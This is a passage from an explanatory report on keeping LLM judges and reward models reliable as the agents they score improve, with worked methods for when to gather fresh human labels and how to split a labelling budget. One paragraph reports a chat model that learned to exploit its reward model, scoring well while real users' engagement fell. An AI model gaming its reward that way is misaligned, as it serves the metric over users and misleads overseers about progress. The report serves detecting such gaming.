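The judge trained on older answers scores 3.5 points lower on newer ones, but the untrained model, which could not have specialised in older answers, drops by 4.7 points. Across the nine combinations of base model and training method that Singh and colleagues tried on these problems, the trained judges lost 3.6 points on average, while the three untrained base models lost 3.5. Most of the drop therefore probably reflects harder pairs, perhaps because stronger models' mistakes are less obvious. Singh and colleagues instead regard such drops as a failure to generalise to stronger models.

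Comparing the two trained judges' scores on the same newer answers gives better evidence that a judge goes out of date. Training on newer answers raised scores by 0.3 to 7.6 points across the nine combinations. The largest gain was for Ministral-8B according to the paper's full results, although its text names Mistral-24B. On MMLU-Pro, a second benchmark that covers many subjects, the gain was 1.3 to 4.4 points. An old judge can therefore do worse than one trained on newer answers, even when the drop in its own score comes mainly from harder cases.

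The team must still be able to run the first judge to make this comparison, because its logged verdicts do not cover new outputs. A team whose provider might withdraw the judge could keep an open-weight model as a second reference. If that model's agreement with the human labels drops as much on fresh cases as the judge's does, harder cases are the more likely explanation.

### When to collect new labels

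*VeriFine* uses an automatic check to decide when to ask people for labels. Every 150 training steps, the driving model answers questions about a fixed set of 2,134 scenes, and both the current judge and the separate evaluator score the answers. The evaluator needs no new labels because experts have already checked its reference answers. Write $\Delta P_t$ for the change in the evaluator's score since the previous check and $\Delta R_t$ for the change in the judge's. The researchers track

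$$\overline{\Delta P}_t=\frac14\sum_{k=0}^{3}\Delta P_{t-k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad G_t=\left|\Delta R_t-\Delta P_t\right|.$$

A small average $\overline{\Delta P}_t$ means the agent has stopped improving, and a large gap $G_t$ means the two scores no longer move together. Either may mean the judge has reached its limit. The gap is the more specific warning, since an agent can also stop improving because it has learned all it can from the data.

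People then score cases from the newest agent and add them to a cumulative set, which began with 433 cases for refining the judge and gained 179 in the second round. The 514 and 218 test cases stay separate. The researchers accept a revised rubric only if it improves agreement on the newest cases without a substantial loss on the older ones. During refinement, the experts may change their own scores after reading the judge's explanations, which could make agreement on those cases look too good. Different annotators therefore label the test cases without seeing the judge's scores, and those labels never change.

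Nie and colleagues had a similar warning sign in their reward models' scores but recognised it too late. The reward models scored the twelfth version of the chat model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on real users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. When Meta released the new version to some users, their engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the win rates on the two kinds of conversation, as a sign that the chat model has learned to exploit the reward model. The 65% threshold comes from a handful of releases by one team, so another team would need to find its own.

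Signals like these are easy to collect but depend on other AI judges, which may share the current judge's errors. Regularly sampling human labels avoids this problem. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice at Netflix, where the judge checks short texts that explain why the service recommends a title. The team started with about 900 labelled explanations and labelled about 300 more each week during its experiments. The weekly sample has fixed proportions of explanations that the judge passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, and is weighted towards newly added titles.

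At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority label is the reference. The system raises an alert if the judge's score on any measure falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's score. It also applies this rule separately to new titles. If everyone finds a week's cases harder, the raters' average falls, which lowers the threshold.

With only three raters, though, the standard deviation is unreliable. If the raters match the majority on 92%, 94% and 96% of cases, the judge has to reach 90%. If they match it on 85%, 94% and 97%, the judge has to reach only about 80%, so one careless rater can lower the threshold by ten points. The judge never fell below the threshold during a five-week trial, which is better evidence against large failures than against small ones.

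Kleinkop and colleagues compared revising a judge's prompt on a fixed schedule with revising it in response to errors. The judge rated 500 turns of conversation with a shopping chatbot on a five-point scale, and the distribution of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. The scheduled revisions took place at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The error-based revisions took place whenever the average error over the latest 20 or 50 turns reached a threshold.

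The most responsive version of the error rule did best. Its average error was 0.47 with one method of rewriting the prompt, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule, and 0.49 with another, compared with 0.59 (the paper elsewhere gives 0.55 for the same schedule). The least responsive version, with a long window and a high threshold, had average errors of 0.56 and 0.54, which was no clear improvement on the fixed schedule.

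In these experiments, people rated every turn immediately after it ended, which few training teams could afford. A rule based on the latest 20 labels is also very noisy when the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts, since the standard error at 80% agreement is nine percentage points. It is more practical to collect a larger batch of labels when a cheap automatic signal changes, and to also schedule a few batches in case the signal misses something.

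The study also found that revising a judge can make it too specialised. Before the change at turn 214, prompts revised by one method had 58% less error than the original prompt, but immediately afterwards they had 12% more. The first judge may therefore handle new cases better than its successors, which is another reason to include it in the comparison.

### Dividing the labels

With a fixed core of cases, a team can compare any two versions of the judge directly and re-score the core at every iteration without buying more labels. But the core becomes less relevant as the agent changes, and a drop in the judge's performance on it may not matter. Chu and colleagues argued this about *J-Zero*'s drop on easy pairs. Fresh cases are relevant because they come from the current agent, but each batch needs new labels and differs in difficulty from the previous one.

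A simple calculation gives a starting point for dividing a budget. Let $B$ be the total number of labels, $n_c$ the size of the core, $R$ the number of fresh batches and $n_f$ the size of each batch, so that $B=n_c+Rn_f$. Suppose the team wants to measure the gap between the judge's agreement on the core and on any one fresh batch. If agreement is similar on both, the variance of that gap is proportional to $1/n_c+1/n_f$. This is smallest when

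$$n_c=\frac{B}{1+\sqrt R},\qquad n_f=\frac{n_c}{\sqrt R}.$$

The table applies the formula to 1,500 labels, with agreement near 80%, a 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Fresh batches | Cases in the core | Cases per batch | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 750 | 5.8 points |
| 4 | 500 | 250 | 8.7 points |
| 9 | 375 | 125 | 11.6 points |
| 20 | 274 | 61 | 15.8 points |

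Labelling a fresh batch at each of twenty iterations is a poor use of this budget because each batch would be too small to reveal any but a very large gap. Four batches would reliably reveal losses like those in *CharacterFlywheel*, where accuracy was 11 to 16 points lower on the next batch of conversations than on the latest batch used in training. The team could schedule two batches in advance and label the other two only when an automatic signal triggers them.

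The core also has to be large enough to detect changes in the judge itself. With twenty corrected tests and a flip rate of 10%, detecting a five-point drop takes 595 cases. Enlarging the core from 500 to 595 leaves 226 cases for each of the four batches and raises the smallest detectable gap only from 8.7 to 8.8 points. The exact split therefore matters little, so a team can size the core first and divide the remaining labels among a few batches.

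The team should draw the fresh batches from the current agent's outputs the same way as the core, at random or in weighted strata. Cases chosen because they were difficult for the judge, like those in the second round of *VeriFine*, help improve the judge but are not suitable for measuring its overall agreement, so a team that wants to do both needs separate samples. Netflix adds each weekly sample to the data for tuning the judge, so each sample provides an independent check only once.

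Results for each batch of fresh cases should stay separate from those for the core. If the judge agrees with people on 82% of 500 core cases and 70% of 250 fresh ones, merging them gives 78%. A chart of the merged results would show agreement falling four points when the fresh cases were added, even if the judge had not changed.

Annotators can change between batches too. To check for this, the team can mix about 50 core cases into each new batch without telling the annotators which ones they are. If the new labels match the stored ones much less often than the original annotators matched each other, the labelling standard has probably changed. With 50 cases, this check detects only large shifts.

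Sometimes people change the labelling standard deliberately. The weekly reviews described by Kong and colleagues revealed problems that did not show up in the agreement scores, such as comparisons between two stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When a problem recurs, Netflix's experts rewrite the labelling guidelines and retune the judge to match. The core's stored labels still follow the old rules, so a judge that follows the new ones will appear to have got worse until people relabel the affected cases.
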